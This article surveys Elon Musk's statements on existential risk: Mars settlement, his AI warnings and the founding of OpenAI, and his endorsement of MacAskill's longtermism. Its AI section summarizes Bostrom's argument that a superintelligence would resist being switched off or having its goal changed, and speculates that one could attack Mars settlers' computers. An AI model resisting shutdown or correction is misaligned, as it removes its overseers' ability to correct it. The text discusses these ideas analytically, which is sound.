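# Elon Musk's statements on existential risk, longtermism and humanity's future

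## The case for life on more than one planet, 2001 to 2026

Elon Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla. He founded SpaceX in 2002, after making a fortune from the online payment company PayPal, and in 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later built ChatGPT. In 2023 he started his own AI company, xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026.

Musk has often defended his work by pointing to dangers that could end human civilization. Philosophers call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse that people survive but never recover from. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our most important moral aims today. The two ideas are related because longtermists count the people who might have lived after an extinction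 as part of the loss.

Musk's oldest argument about humanity's future is that life should become "multiplanetary", his word for life established on more than one planet and able to survive if supplies from Earth stop.

### From a greenhouse to a rocket company

In 2001, before he decided to build rockets, Musk was planning a philanthropic mission called Mars Oasis, which he described to the journalist Jeffrey Kluger in CBS News' *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk on putting boots on the moon and Mars* (2019). A small lander would carry seeds in dried nutrient gel to Mars. The gel would take up water on arrival, the seeds would sprout, and a camera would send back a picture of green plants against red ground. Musk hoped the picture would excite the public, and that public excitement would lead Congress to raise NASA's budget. He expected to lose half his PayPal money on the mission.

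American rockets cost more than Musk could afford, so in 2001 and early 2002 he went to Russia to buy decommissioned ballistic missiles, but the sellers kept raising the price. He also came to think that the greenhouse would not solve the underlying problem. Companies threw their rockets away after each flight, and at those prices even a doubled NASA budget might buy only a "flags and footprints" visit to Mars. He founded SpaceX to lower the price of launches. He has said he thought the company was "90% likely to fail", so at first he refused other people's money.

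Musk told Kluger that his early plan came from disappointment that nobody had gone further than the Apollo Moon landings. Extinction plays no part in this account. In July 2026 he gave a darker origin, writing on his social network X that Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels and the fall of Rome had convinced him that consciousness must spread beyond Earth "to avoid a potentially infinite dark age". (Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a Tesla accessory seller's blog, reproduces the post.) Such a dark age would be an existential risk in the second sense, a loss without extinction.

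Musk's two reasons for settling Mars are compatible, but his emphasis has shifted between them. In 2015, as Stranger's Guide quotes him, he gave a "defensive reason" alongside the prospect of "an amazing adventure". In 2019 he told Kluger that it was "really" about having an exciting future, and added the defensive reasons second. By February 2026 he was calling the security of civilization "the overriding priority".

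### The argument in four steps

Musk has made the defensive case in pieces, across talks, interviews and posts. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Conscious life may exist only on Earth.
2. A civilization confined to one planet will eventually suffer a catastrophe that ends it.
3. The period in which people are able to leave may be short.
4. So people should build a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere, and soon.

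For the first step, Musk relies on the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1950 asked colleagues at Los Alamos "Where is everybody?" Intelligent life elsewhere seems likely, yet nobody has found a sign of it. *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a 2023 post in which Musk called the absence of aliens the "scariest answer" to the puzzle. He does not claim to know that we are alone. *Elon Musk says his religion is 'one of curiosity'* (Mollman, 2024) reports that in a January 2024 interview with the commentator Ben Shapiro, he proposed assuming it "until we actually have firm evidence to the contrary". This rule for acting under uncertainty requires less than proof, because wrongly assuming that we have company would be the worse mistake.

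Musk added a second argument in September 2019, at a presentation in Texas on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing for the Moon and Mars. He said that Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has several hundred million years left before the expanding Sun overheats it. If conscious life had taken 10 percent longer to evolve, or about 450 million more years, it would have run out of time. Inverse's *Elon Musk calls on the public to "preserve human consciousness" with Starship* reports that Musk concluded from this that consciousness is "a very rare and precious thing".

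The reasoning is suggestive, but it rests on a sample of one planet. We would expect intelligence to appear late if it usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, but its late arrival on Earth could also be chance. The Sun is also no reason to hurry, since a deadline hundreds of millions of years away would leave time for almost any program.

The second step is close to a truism over long enough periods. In a 2017 article, quoted by Bergan (2017), Musk wrote that if people stay on Earth forever "there will be some eventual extinction event". For example, a constant risk of one in a thousand per century would give civilization an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years. Civilization could avoid eventual extinction only if the risk fell over time. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, makes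 the same point to investors. It describes the threats to a one-planet civilization as "unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale" and adds that the company does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs.

The urgency therefore has to come from step three, which Musk presents as a precaution rather than a forecast. He said in 2019 that the window had opened for the first time in 4.5 billion years and that there was "some chance" it would not stay open for long. He told Shapiro that it might stay open for a long time or a short one, and that it would be unwise to count on a long time. He put it more strongly to the podcaster Joe Rogan, calling the project "a race against time" to make Mars self-sufficient before civilization reaches "some sort of future fork in the road", according to *Marketing Mars* in the Chico News & Review.

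Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics, objects to this step in particular. In a February 2025 essay that Rogelberg summarizes, she argues that a "desperate race against catastrophe" can justify "technological escalation at any cost" and crowds out slower political and social work. Her objection concerns how people act on the premises, not whether the premises are true. People who take a precaution without estimating the probability of the catastrophe can't tell how much haste is enough.

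The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the survival of conscious life matters enough to justify the expense. This premise is the part of the argument closest to longtermism. Musk supplied it in a December 2025 podcast interview, which appears in The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025), when he said that increasing the amount of consciousness in the universe is generally "a good thing".

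### The light and the candle

Musk's best-known image for making life multiplanetary is a small light, sometimes a candle, in a dark universe. Roam, in *The Blueprint*, credits the candle to an interview that Musk gave the journalist Ross Andersen for *Aeon* magazine in 2014. That attribution is doubtful, because in the passage that Gizmodo's *We Have a "Duty" to Explore Space, Says Elon Musk* took from the interview, Musk makes a "strong humanitarian argument" for safeguarding "the existence of humanity" in plain words, without mentioning a candle. The light appears in his statements by 2015 and the candle by 2023.

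| Date | Setting | Words | Quoted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Public remarks | "the light of consciousness as we know it is not extinguished" | Stranger's Guide |
| September 2019 | Starship presentation | "take whatever steps we can to preserve the light of consciousness" | Inverse |
| 21 March 2021 | Twitter | "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" | Roam |
| 28 October 2021 | Twitter | "get humanity to Mars and preserve the light of consciousness" | Roam |
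| 2023 | X | "the only tiny candle of consciousness in an abyss of darkness" | Rogelberg |
| January 2024 | Shapiro interview | "the tiny candle of consciousness that constitutes humanity" | Mollman |
| 22 January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | "ensure that the light of consciousness is not extinguished" | Rogelberg |
| 1 June 2026 | SpaceX prospectus | "the light of consciousness will not be tied to a single planet" | SpaceX |

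Musk draws the same practical conclusion in every row, but his confidence that we are alone has gone up and down. In 2019 he said consciousness "appears" to be very rare. In the 2023 post he called humanity the only candle, without qualification, and at Davos he hedged again, saying "it might only be us".

The use of the image has changed too. In March 2021, Musk defended his wealth by tweeting that he was "accumulating resources" for this purpose, as Jacobin's *We Don't Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021) notes. He had made the same claim in a 2017 article, writing that he had no other motive for acquiring assets, according to Inverse. Five years after the tweet, the image appears in the same words in a public company's mission statement.

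Musk's argument also shifts from saving humanity in the 2014 passage to saving consciousness in most of the later versions. "Consciousness" is a wider term that could also cover machine minds.

### Would a settlement work as a backup?

In 2015 Musk told the blog Wait But Why, in Inverse's paraphrase, that space could serve as a backup hard drive for humanity. A backup has to keep working when the original fails, and it must not fail from the same cause. Musk accepts both conditions. He said in December 2025 that a catastrophe on one planet should leave the other one alive, and that "just visiting" would not count.

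The first condition is very demanding, and some of the best evidence for that comes from Musk. He told Andersen in 2014 that settlers would have to mine and refine every material in a place with no trees, no oil and no ready supply of oxygen. He also calculated that moving a million settlers, at 100 people per flight, would take 10,000 flights, and that about ten cargo flights for each of those would bring the total to roughly 100,000. Even a million people might be too few. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Musk said that number already assumes "an incredible amount of productivity" from each of them.

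His later plans are smaller but still very large, and SpaceX has not yet landed anything on Mars. In 2019 he spoke of landing a million tons there. In May 2025 he described sending 500 ships in 2033 with up to 300 tons each, or up to 150,000 tons in all. At that rate, a million tons would take seven launch windows, spread over 13 years.

In *Um, No, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, Becker calls the plan for a self-sufficient city of a million by 2050 "ludicrously implausible". Jacobin shares Musk's goal but expects the work to take millennia and to need public money. Musk's timetable in 2024, quoted in Noema's *The Mars Delusion*, was "maybe a city in 20 years, but for sure in 30, civilization secured". The weak point is the claim that civilization would be secured, because a city that still imported its medicines or computer chips would die some years after the supply ships stopped.

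Shelters on Earth are the obvious cheaper alternative. People in a deep, well-stocked bunker would have Earth's gravity and atmosphere, and could one day walk outside. An asteroid strike or a nuclear war would have to do extraordinary damage to make Earth as hostile as Mars already is. The best argument against relying on shelters is that they only help against disasters that pass. If a tyranny lasted, or a pathogen persisted in the environment, the survivors would come out into the same danger, whereas a second civilization would be somewhere else. This argument is sound in principle, but it applies only to a settlement that already meets the first condition, so for the coming decades shelters look like the better investment against most disasters.

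In 2019, Kluger asked Musk whether the effort that went into SpaceX would save more lives if it went into clean energy. Musk replied that Tesla had brought sustainable energy forward by ten years, perhaps twenty, but that the world would get there anyway and his full attention might gain only "a couple years" more. He preferred to accept that delay and still have SpaceX. This is a reasonable way to decide how to spend his own time, but it does not settle how a society should spend its money.

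*The Economist* objected on moral grounds that "seeking to make Earth expendable" is a bad reason to settle other planets. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary* asks whether it is the magazine's reasoning that is misguided. The question has some merit, since people who back up their files usually still care about the originals. Musk rejects the idea of Mars as an escape for billionaires. In December 2025, he said that early settlers would face cramped quarters, worse food and a much higher risk of death, and that being multiplanetary means "Earth's got to be good and you need another planet".

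The value of a backup depends on the second condition, independence. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance of ruin in some period. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1%. If half of the danger comes from causes that would destroy both planets, the chance is about 5%, so the backup only halves the risk. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would affect one planet, but wars and engineered diseases might affect both.

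On 25 July 2026, Musk wrote to a critic whom Basenor does not name, "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars," and argued that the difficulty of the journey reduces the risk. His argument is reasonable for disease, since a six-month flight would act as a long quarantine. Distance gives much less protection against anything that can travel by radio, which is why people ask whether AI would follow settlers to Mars.

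### From Mars first to Moon first

For most of SpaceX's history, its main destination was Mars. Musk said in 2017 that "we should have a lunar base by now", but he never treated one as a necessary step. In early 2025 he said that SpaceX would go straight to Mars, and he called the Moon "a distraction" in a post quoted in BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base* (2026).

That June the investor Peter Thiel, a friend of Musk's, told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that 2024 was the year Musk "stopped believing in Mars". In the full sentence, printed by Gizmodo, Thiel specified that Musk had stopped believing in it "not as a silly science tech project, but as a political project", meaning a place beyond the reach of governments and ideologies on Earth. UnHerd (2025) reported the remark more broadly, as the abandonment of Musk's vision. Thiel traced the change to a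 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his AI could follow Musk to Mars. In an excerpt from the interview on the blog New Savanna (2025), Douthat counters that Musk may simply have decided he had to win some political battles first.

Musk's public statements from those months support Douthat. In April 2025 he said he hoped a Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026, and in May he told Fox News that settling Mars was essential to the long-term survival of civilization. But Thiel was recounting a private dinner, so he may have accurately reported a doubt that Musk didn't express publicly. Musk came closest to replying in posts in July 2026, in which he denied ever thinking that Mars was beyond the reach of danger.

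On 8 February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon", in a post that *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) prints in full. His reason was speed. Ships can leave for Mars only once every 26 months and take six months to get there, while they can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. Over ten years, that allows four or five chances to learn from mistakes on trips to Mars, compared with more than 350 on trips to the Moon. He thought a lunar city could be built in under ten years and a Martian one in "20+ years", with work on the Martian city starting in five to seven years. The next day he added that the Moon would quickly give life a foothold beyond Earth, in case of a natural or man-made disaster.

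These facts about orbits were just as true when Musk called the Moon a distraction. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* (2026) makes this point and looks for other causes for his change of mind. The White House wanted astronauts on the Moon by 2028, ahead of China, and SpaceX was under pressure to speed up the lander it was building for NASA. The company was also preparing to sell shares and had just bought xAI. On 11 February Musk told xAI's staff that he wanted lunar factories to build AI satellites and an electromagnetic launcher to throw them into deep space, none of which a backup for civilization needs. Speed is a reason to choose the Moon, but the new business plan better explains why Musk chose it in 2026.

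The Moon is also a weaker backup than Mars. Robert Zubrin, a longtime advocate of Mars settlement, called the decision "a huge mistake", partly because the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. Musk conceded that fuel is relatively scarce there. He said in July that Mars's distance would help to protect it. A lunar city would have much less of that protection, because the Moon is only two days away, a short trip that Musk praised in February.

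Mars formally remains the final goal. In January 2026, weeks before the announcement, SpaceX awarded Musk a billion shares that vest only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Ervine (2026) points out in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* that the award has no time limit, so Musk would not forfeit it if SpaceX went to the Moon first. Gioino (2026) also found no date for the colony in the prospectus, as reported in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*.

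Musk's estimate for a Martian city has hardly changed since 2024, when he said 20 to 30 years, but his dates for the first flights have changed more. Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* that in July 2026 he forecast tens of thousands of people at a Moon base within ten years, a figure he admitted was outrageous given that only about a dozen people have ever been there. In the same interview, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, he aimed to send the first supplies to both the Moon and Mars by the end of 2026 and to land people on Mars within five years. In February he had expected only to begin work on a Mars city in five to seven years. After Musk's posts of 25 July, Basenor reported that the late-2026 launch window for Mars would pass without a SpaceX mission.

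## Warnings about artificial intelligence, 2012 to 2018

Musk's worry about AI seems to have started with an objection to his plan for Mars. In 2012 he met Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind, at a conference, and Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory. In the canteen, Musk listed the disasters that a settlement on Mars might survive, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and even decide to dispose of them. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk said nothing for almost a minute. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

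Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report a more pointed reply, in which Hassabis said the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too. (A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field.) This reply gives Musk a reason to doubt that leaving Earth would help, whereas the one in Isaacson's account gives him another reason to leave.

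The doubt is serious because a superintelligence that tried to get people out of its way on Earth would probably try to do the same on Mars, and it would have better rockets for getting there. It might not even need rockets, since settlers would depend on computers for their air and water, and it could attack those computers by radio. A signal from Earth takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. A second planet would still be useful if AI did its damage indirectly, for example by helping someone to start a war or design a disease. It would offer almost no protection against a hostile superintelligence, the danger that Musk came to rank first.

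Musk still wanted to colonize Mars. In March 2023 he told Isaacson that getting there was "now far more pressing", and he speculated about how long people had to build a colony before an AI apocalypse destroyed civilization on Earth. This urgency makes sense only if the colony would be safe from the AI.

Musk's investment gave him little influence over DeepMind. When he heard in late 2013 that Google planned to buy the company, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop the sale. He told Hassabis over Skype that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Musk's friend, should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Musk may have helped to bring it about, because he had bragged to Page about his stake in DeepMind, according to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong of a 2026 biography of Hassabis. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) notes that he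 told CNBC in June 2014 that he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", so he did not invent this reason for investing later.

### The tweets of August 2014

Musk's best-known early warnings are two tweets from 3 August 2014. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, by Pasick, reproduces both. In the first, Musk recommended the book *Superintelligence* and urged people to be "super careful with AI", which he thought might be "more dangerous than nukes". In the second, he hoped that humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but feared that this was "increasingly probable".

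A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. Musk was suggesting that humanity's role might be to start something greater and then become unnecessary.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book Musk recommended, argues that high intelligence does not imply humane goals, because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. People could build a superintelligence that cared about human welfare, but Bostrom thinks it would probably be "technically easier" to build one that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi. That machine could calculate more decimals if it used more computers, and people would be using the matter and energy it needed, so it could threaten them without malice. It would also have a reason to stop its makers from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would mean fewer decimals.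 If it were much more intelligent than they were, it might succeed, and they would have no second chance to correct it.

Many AI researchers at the time thought these dangers were too remote to worry about. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), replies that people can support some safety research without thinking the danger is close or even likely, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance. This is a good reply to Ng, but it supports a weaker claim than Musk's, which was that the bad outcome was becoming probable.

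### What Musk said at MIT

On 24 October 2014, Musk took questions at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, an audience member prompted his remarks on AI by calling it possibly the biggest "gamechanger" ever and asking whether he planned to enter the field, what he thought of it, and whether it was close to ready.

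Musk said that people should be very careful with artificial intelligence. "If I had to guess at what our biggest existential threat is," he said, "it's probably that." He was coming to favor government oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", to keep people from doing anything very foolish. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," a line that made the news. He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure that he can control the demon and turns out to be wrong.

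Musk never said whether he planned to enter the field, which he did fourteen months later. He also did not directly answer the follow-up question, whether this meant that there would be "no HAL 9000 going to Mars", a joke about the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He replied only that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind. The question was close to the objection that Hassabis had raised two years earlier.

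He hedged the claim about the biggest threat twice, with "if I had to guess" and "probably". (Live Science heard "if I were to guess", which means the same.) It was also a ranking and not a probability, since the biggest of several threats can still be unlikely. Press reports often dropped the hedge:

- Live Science quoted it in the article but left it out of the headline.
- Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms".
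- Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* opens with the phrase "biggest existential threat there is", which does not appear in the transcript, and gives the hedged version further down.
- Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* attributes the flat claim to Musk with no hedge at all.

CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, quoted Musk in full. Reporters who left out his qualifications had some excuse, because he was tentative about ranking AI as the biggest existential threat and about regulating it, but not when he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

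### An open letter and a gift

Tegmark and four others had founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, in the spring of 2014. In January 2015 the institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers, which Musk also attended. The meeting led to an open letter that more than 8,000 people, including Musk, eventually signed. The signers wanted the field to aim for beneficial intelligence instead of "undirected intelligence", and the letter came with a list of research topics that would help.

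At the conference, Musk pledged to fund an AI safety research program. That month, the institute announced that the gift was $10 million. Tegmark published a photograph, dated 4 January, of the president of the main American association of AI researchers sharing Musk's excitement moments after the pledge.

The letter is much milder than the MIT answer. Researchers could sign it without believing that AI was the biggest threat to humanity or that governments should regulate it, which is partly why so many did. Musk's method had changed more than his views, and he now expressed his concern in a form that the field would accept.

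### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk has often attributed the founding of OpenAI to a quarrel with Page. On 28 April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favours their own species. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk placed the exchange in 2015. Isaacson dates it to 2013.

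| Account | Date of the quarrel | Basis | Page's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 18 July 2015, at a party in Napa Valley | He was there | "specieist" |
| Isaacson | Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley | Biography written with Musk's cooperation | "specist" |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday party | Interviews that included two guests | "specieist" |
| Roytburg | 2015 | Musk's testimony | "specieist" |

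July 2015 is the better date, because Tegmark gives the exact day and published his account within about two years. Isaacson may be describing an earlier round of the same argument, since he reports that Musk repeatedly raised the subject with Page late at night. But Isaacson also seems to have another event out of order. He puts the only meeting of a Google "safety council", held at SpaceX, before Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015. Metz and colleagues date the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, apparently the same gathering, to 14 August.

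If the quarrel happened in 2013, it explains why Musk tried to stop Page from getting control of DeepMind. If it happened in July 2015, it came a year and a half after Google bought DeepMind and a few weeks before Musk had dinner with the future founders of OpenAI.

Musk is therefore not the only source for the quarrel or the insult. Tegmark is not a neutral witness, because Musk had just funded his institute, but he treats Page generously and calls his case eloquent. Accounts of Page's position differ, and none comes from Page himself. The harshest detail rests on Musk's word. In testimony quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Tegmark remembers Page arguing more hopefully that digital life was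 the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. The guests who spoke to Metz and colleagues recalled something in between, a future in which many kinds of intelligence compete for resources and the best one wins.

Musk told Page that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable. Page had a point, and Musk's own language makes it hard to dismiss. If consciousness is what matters, it should not matter whether a human or a machine has it. Musk's best answer, as Tegmark reports it, was to ask how Page could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Machines might replace humanity without being conscious at all, and then the consciousness Musk valued would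 be lost. Page doesn't seem to have taken that possibility seriously, since he told Tegmark at dinner that evening that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring.

The insult alone does not explain OpenAI's founding. Musk also testified that he focused more intently on AI risk after meetings with Obama and Google had failed to address it, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. He once called the insult "the last straw" in the friendship, but in 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the break was "over OpenAI" and that the key moment was his recruiting of the researcher Ilya Sutskever, as Fortune (2023) reports.

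### Did OpenAI speed up the race?

Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Musk gave it at least $38 million. The founders had decided that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by large companies, because the systems could check and balance one another. Musk wanted "a Linux version of AI", after the free operating system whose code anyone can use and change.

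Their answer fits a fear of monopoly better than it fits Bostrom's argument. Spreading the technology around is a sensible defence against one company using AI to dominate everyone else, but it also gives more laboratories the chance to build a machine that nobody can control. It is therefore a strange response to Musk's own earlier warning at MIT about the man who is sure he can control the demon.

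Some people rejected the premise of these warnings. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, wrote that history suggests humans eventually harness technology and not the other way around. That has been true so far, but no earlier technology could make its own plans.

The more damaging objection is that OpenAI accelerated the race Musk feared. Metz and colleagues describe a paradox in which the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it, each believing that they alone can keep it safe. Later events support the objection. OpenAI was meant to restrain Google, but it became a strong competitor, as did Anthropic, a laboratory founded in 2021 by researchers who left OpenAI because they disliked its commercial turn. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried out a chatbot of its own.

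Musk replies that the alternative was worse. He told Fridman that Google had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world", practically unlimited money, and a leader who did not care about safety. In court he said, "There was no counterbalance," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury that Musk's real concern had been winning the race with Google.

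OpenAI did not start the race. In 2012 Google had already outbid Baidu and Microsoft, at $44 million, to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever. But Musk's reply about who controls AI does not answer the objection about how fast it arrives, and that objection looks right. A counterbalance also makes people safer only if it stays more careful than the company it balances, and Musk himself says that OpenAI did not. In late 2017 he tried to take control of the laboratory and join it to Tesla. The other founders refused, and he announced his departure in February 2018.

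### Regulation and the brain chip

Musk also kept asking for government oversight. In May 2015 he explained the risk to Obama in a one-to-one meeting and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but Musk realized the president would not act.

At a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island in July 2017, Musk repeated the request for AI oversight he had made at MIT, with more confidence and a more definite plan. He told them that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization, and that governments had to regulate it before it did harm, because by the time they reacted it would be too late. He proposed an agency that would find out what companies were doing before writing any rules. When Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, questioned regulating something before anyone knew what it was, Musk answered that the agency's first job would be to learn about it. State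 governors were an odd audience for the request, since he had said in 2014 that the oversight might have to be national and international.

Musk also pursued a technical remedy through Neuralink, a company he co-founded in 2016 that makes implants connecting the brain to a computer. Isaacson reports that Musk thought AI would be safer if it were tied closely to people and acted as an extension of their will, instead of developing goals of its own. Musk repeated this reasoning in his 2026 testimony, where he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

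A faster connection would help people tell a machine what they want, but it would not make the machine have the same goals, which is the problem Bostrom describes. And if the artificial half of the partnership became far more capable than the human half, it's hard to see what would keep the human in charge. The idea is also closer to Page's view than Musk's account of their quarrel suggests. According to Metz and colleagues, Page had predicted in Napa that humans would eventually merge with artificially intelligent machines.

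## Endorsing longtermism while naming other dangers, 2017 to 2022

In July 2017, the month he asked state governors to regulate AI, Musk tweeted that the world's population was "accelerating towards collapse" and that few people seemed to notice or care. Over the next five years he named several more dangers, ranked them in ways that are hard to reconcile, and endorsed a book about how much the distant future should matter to us.

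### "A close match for my philosophy"

The book was *What We Owe the Future*, by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and includes many longtermists. On 29 April 2022 he announced on Twitter that the book was available for pre-order. He wrote that it made the case for longtermism, which he defined as the view that improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time".

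On 2 August 2022, Musk shared that post and added, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." The book came out in the United States on 16 August, and Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* noted that it was not yet out. Musk may have seen an advance copy, but his tweet doesn't show that he had read the book. "This" could refer to the book or only to the one-sentence definition above it.

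The definition is easy to accept because it makes the long-run future "a" priority, which leaves room for others, and doesn't mention Mars, AI or birth rates. Some journalists read more into the tweet. The Conversation treated it as an endorsement of MacAskill's effective altruism, and The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk’s Number* reported that Musk had called MacAskill's "giving philosophy" similar to his own. The post Musk shared did not mention giving, and a person can care deeply about the distant future without thinking he should donate his money wherever it does the most good.

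### What MacAskill argues

MacAskill's case has three premises: future people count morally as much as people alive today, there could be very many of them, and what we do now can affect whether they live and how well.

The second premise gives the argument much of its force. MacAskill estimates that 80 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, according to Big Issue. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth 80 million lives on average, more than almost any charity could save.

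The calculation works only if something is lost when people never come to exist. Many philosophers doubt this, because nobody exists to miss out. MacAskill thinks it is a loss if those people's lives would have been good enough, so he calls early extinction "a truly enormous tragedy".

MacAskill describes two ways to improve the long-term future. Preventing extinction, or a permanent collapse of civilization, increases how much future life there is, while improving the values that guide civilization makes that life better. Values can last a long time, and he does not think that good ones win automatically. He argues, for example, that slavery might never have been abolished if history had gone differently. He particularly fears "value lock-in", in which one set of values takes hold for an extremely long time, perhaps because the people who hold it control advanced AI.

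Musk's usual argument is about the first route. He wants consciousness to survive and spread, and he rarely asks whether the conscious beings will be happy.

### How close is the match?

The two men agree that extinction would be among the worst things that could happen, and both look unusually far ahead. Musk brought up the expanding Sun with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, then told him, "don't hold your breath," according to Deccan Herald.

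Musk and MacAskill also agree on climate change. In a passage quoted in Schliesser (2022), *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, MacAskill expects warming of seven to ten degrees to do enormous harm to poor tropical countries, but finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". Similarly, in SFcrowsnest's *Elon Musk interview*, Musk does not think climate change is "the end of the world", but thinks the risk grows the longer the move to sustainable energy takes. Both want to stop burning fossil fuels. MacAskill (2022), in *The Case for Longtermism*, calls this a "win-win" because air pollution from those fuels already kills millions of people every year.

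MacAskill and Musk partly agree on AI. MacAskill ranks AI with the wrong goals as one of the two most severe extinction threats, and his worry about lock-in resembles Musk's objection to Larry Page controlling the technology. But MacAskill's other top threat is engineered disease, which Musk warns about much less. In March 2020 Musk tweeted, "The coronavirus panic is dumb."

MacAskill and Musk also agree only partly about birth rates. MacAskill worries that technological progress could stall for hundreds or thousands of years, partly because a shrinking population would have fewer researchers. He thinks a long stagnation would make extinction or collapse more likely and might leave society with worse values. Writing in New Statesman (2022), the technology critic Paris Marx likened MacAskill's views on having children and settling space to Musk's. The comparison is partly fair, but MacAskill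 treats falling birth rates as one cause of a long stagnation, while Musk has called them the biggest danger of all.

Musk and MacAskill disagree about when to settle space. MacAskill answered Musk's tweet with a detailed thread about where he agreed and disagreed, and The New York Times reports that near-term space settlement was one of the disagreements. MacAskill's book suggests a reason. After looking at nuclear winter, extreme warming and the exhaustion of fossil fuels, he concludes that civilization is very resilient and would probably recover from a collapse. If so, people could lose the ability to leave Earth and later regain it, which makes Musk's argument for Mars much less urgent.

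Musk conflicts most sharply with effective altruism over people alive now. Effective altruists try to help strangers as much as neighbors, and early members promised at least 10 percent of their income to highly cost-effective charities, such as those that provide bed nets against malaria. MacAskill argues that the best ways of helping people today overlap remarkably with the best ways of helping posterity. The Conversation found Musk's record uneven when measured against the movement's principles. The gap widened in February 2025, when Musk, then cutting government spending for President Trump, boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". USAID was the American agency that paid for malaria and HIV programs in poor countries. Later that month he told Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy", though he added that he believed in empathy and wanted people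 to feel it for civilization as a whole.

The tweet was therefore accurate about the general idea and about some of the risks. "Close match" is too strong for the whole book.

### MacAskill's dealings with Musk

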